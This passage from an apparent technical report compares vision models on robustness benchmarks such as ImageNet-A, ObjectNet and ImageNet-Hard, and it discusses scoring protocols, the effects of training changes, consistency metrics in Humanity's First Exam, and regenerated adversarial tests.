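| ObjectNet, 313 classes | 2025 | Perception Encoder G, zero-shot | 79.0% | Bolya and colleagues |

ImageNet-Hard is the only newer test with comparable scores from two dates, and its top score rose 3.2 points in three years, from 39.0% to 42.2%. BEiTv2-L's 62.5% cannot be compared with these scores because it covers only the images that come from ImageNet. The rest are mostly sketches and ObjectNet photographs, and BEiTv2-L can have scored at most about 22% on them, since no classifier exceeded 42.2% on the whole set. Guo's classifiers include 22 zero-shot models and 14 with large-scale pretraining, but not the leading multimodal language models of 2026, which might do better.

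The 2026 figure for ImageNet-D is an even poorer guide to how the best models perform, because Sivakumar and colleagues averaged over fairly small classifiers. Those classifiers scored only 27.1% on ImageNet-A, where Perception Encoder had reached 92.6% a year earlier.

The same model can get very different scores under different protocols. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested Perception Encoder with linear probing.

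| Test set | Perception Encoder, zero-shot | Perception Encoder, linear probing | DINOv3, linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 85.4% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 92.6% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| ObjectNet | 88.2% | 80.2% | 79.0% |

Compared with zero-shot classification, linear probing raises Perception Encoder's accuracy on ImageNet by 3.9 points and lowers it on ObjectNet by 8.0. The added layer may learn cues typical of ImageNet's photographs that are less useful elsewhere, as seems to have happened with CLIP. The number of possible answers may also differ between the two protocols. A table that mixed their results would show a decline on ObjectNet with no change in the underlying model.

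### The usual ObjectNet subset

Most published ObjectNet scores cover only the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. Bolya and colleagues argue that this rewards models for doing well on ImageNet's classes rather than on objects in general, so they also tested seven models on all 313 ObjectNet classes. The table shows zero-shot results for three of those models.

| Model | 113 classes | 313 classes |
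|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder G | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| InternVL-C | 80.6% | 67.2% |

Perception Encoder's lead over InternVL-C grows from 7.6 points on the subset to 11.8 on the full set, and its lead over SigLIP 2 grows from 0.2 to 0.9. Scores on the subset are therefore higher and closer together, but all seven models rank in the same order on both sets.

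The scores are lower partly because models choose among 313 classes instead of 113, which gives them more ways to be wrong about every picture. Weaker recognition of classes outside ImageNet may also lower them. To separate the two effects, researchers could give models all 313 class names and compare their accuracy on classes inside and outside ImageNet.

### What makes scores rise

Bolya and colleagues provide the best evidence that improved training can raise accuracy without new images. They started from a standard CLIP recipe and added changes one after another, training each version on the same 2.3 billion captioned images with about the same computing. The table gives the percentage-point gain from each change. The six test sets are ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

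| Change | ImageNet | Average of six test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Different optimiser, faster learning | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Final training stage at 336 pixels instead of 224 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Extra encoding of each patch's position | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Attention pooling | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Stronger data augmentation | not given | +0.7 |

Without the change in resolution, the gains from these steps total 4.3 points on the six sets. Stronger augmentation, which included heavy cropping and changes in brightness, raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points. The gains might differ if the changes were made in another order. The step to larger batches also doubled the number of training examples by repeating the same images.

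Results from DINOv3, which learns from images without captions, also suggest that features have improved. With linear probing, it scored 12.6 points higher than DINOv2 on ObjectNet and 5.2 higher on ImageNet-A, but only 1.1 higher on ImageNet. DINOv3 has about six times as many parameters and different training data, so the comparison cannot show which difference helped.

Higher resolution gave the largest single gain in the table, and it helped more on the six sets than on ImageNet. EVA-18B, a model with 17.5 billion parameters, shows a similar pattern. Its 336-pixel version beats its 224-pixel version by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and 1.4 on ObjectNet, but by only 0.1 on ImageNet.

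Larger inputs can also reduce a model's accuracy if its training did not prepare it for them. When Siméoni and colleagues increased the input size of a small supervised ConvNeXt from 256 to 512 pixels, its accuracy on ObjectNet fell from 44.5% to 27.1%. Versions of the network trained to imitate DINOv3 were more accurate at the larger size.

The gain from training on images like those in the tests is harder to measure. After Bolya and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model on 22 million captioned videos, its score rose by 1.4 points on ImageNet-A and about 1.1 on ObjectNet, compared with 0.2 on ImageNet. Video frames may show objects from more angles and in messier settings than captioned photographs do, which would make the training data more like the test images.

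The captions might also have helped, because a language model had rewritten them in detail. But in an earlier experiment, ObjectNet accuracy rose from 85.8% to 87.1% even with captions that contained only each video's title and description, which suggests the frames themselves matter. That experiment had no control model trained for the same extra time on ordinary pictures, and nobody has removed frames that resemble ObjectNet and retrained the model.

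On tests built from images that earlier models got wrong, scores can also rise partly because new models share fewer errors with the model used to select the images. If OpenCLIP models, which did badly on ImageNet-Hard, were replaced by models unlike CLIP, scores could rise without any general improvement in vision. Accuracy on a random sample of the unfiltered images would then stay the same.

### Humanity's First Exam

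A stricter scoring rule can separate the top models' scores again without making the pictures harder. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, 316 of them with an image. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that test the same skill but change details such as names or layout.

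Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Single-try accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. The stricter measure, family consistency, is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. If a model gets a question right in c of its six tries, the chance that four tries drawn at random are all correct is

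C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from c. The score for a family is the product of this value over its four questions.

If a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers for a family, its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or 95.8%, but its consistency is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models were 96 to 98% correct on one try. Their consistency, the share of questions for which all 16 answers were right, averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, a spread of about 12 points compared with about 2 on one try. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right for only 61% of questions (0.97¹⁶). The actual average is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a small share of the questions.

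The top models score higher than people on a single try. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but selection raised that figure, because Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. Human accuracy was 80.3% before this and later checks. People did not answer the same question repeatedly, so the 86% cannot be compared with human consistency.

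To be selected, each original question also had to draw at least one wrong answer when five models from earlier in 2026 tried it four times each. This screen is much weaker than ImageNet-D's because a model could fail once and still answer correctly in its other tries. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions between May and July 2026, and by November the best models had nearly solved them by the single-try measure.

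Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, though only 58% of the questions had images. Questions with images must therefore have had at least about twice the error rate of questions without them. Extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. If the 73% covers all 18 models, it mostly describes the weaker ones, because the top five gave only about a tenth of the 5,552 wrong answers.

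It is now rare for almost all strong models to fail on the same picture when people find it easy. *HumanVQA* has 518 questions that at least 85% of participants answered correctly. All eleven strong models solved 261 of these, and only two were missed by nine or more models. A filter that kept only questions nearly every strong model fails would therefore discard almost all of the easy ones.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) argues for checking that people can solve each question, regardless of how models do on it. It uses this approach for 2,876 short-answer perception questions that test skills from reading text to tracking objects.

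### Tests remade for each generation of models

Some researchers want to replace fixed tests with ones that software can regenerate as models improve. Sivakumar and colleagues describe their Goldilocks method as a step in this direction. It builds new pictures around the failures of a chosen "filter" model. They repeated the process with five other filter models, and accuracy fell each time. The method can therefore produce a new hard test after models have solved the old one.

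Low scores on a new edition of a benchmark do not show that vision models have stopped improving. If each new edition keeps the pictures on which a current model does worst, that model will score low however good it has become.

Scores from different editions are also hard to compare. With one detail added to each caption, four classifiers averaged 77.0% on images generated by SDXL and 61.3% on images generated by PixArt-Σ. Using a different generator in a new edition could therefore change the average score by almost 16 points for the same models. Even with the default settings, the average at three details per caption was 24.0% in one comparison and 31.6% in another.

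Tests that use real photographs have the problem too, since the same network gets clearly different scores on unusual contexts and textures in the two versions of OOD-CV.

Companies make comparisons harder when they drop tests that their models have nearly solved. Deveci and Ataman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often stopped reporting a test after reaching a high score and moved to a newer or harder version. Of the 25 tests on which no model had reached 80%, 15 dated from 2025, eight dated from 2024, and two were older video tests.

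Benchmark makers can keep editions partly comparable by testing older models on each new one. Suppose an older model scores 70% on the first edition and 45% on the second, while a newer one scores 60% on the second. The newer model leads by 15 points on the same pictures, although comparing its 60% with the older model's 70% would suggest a decline. Comparing the two models on the second edition is fair only if the makers used neither to select its pictures. Including a fixed set of images in every edition would also measure change over time directly, until models solve that set too.
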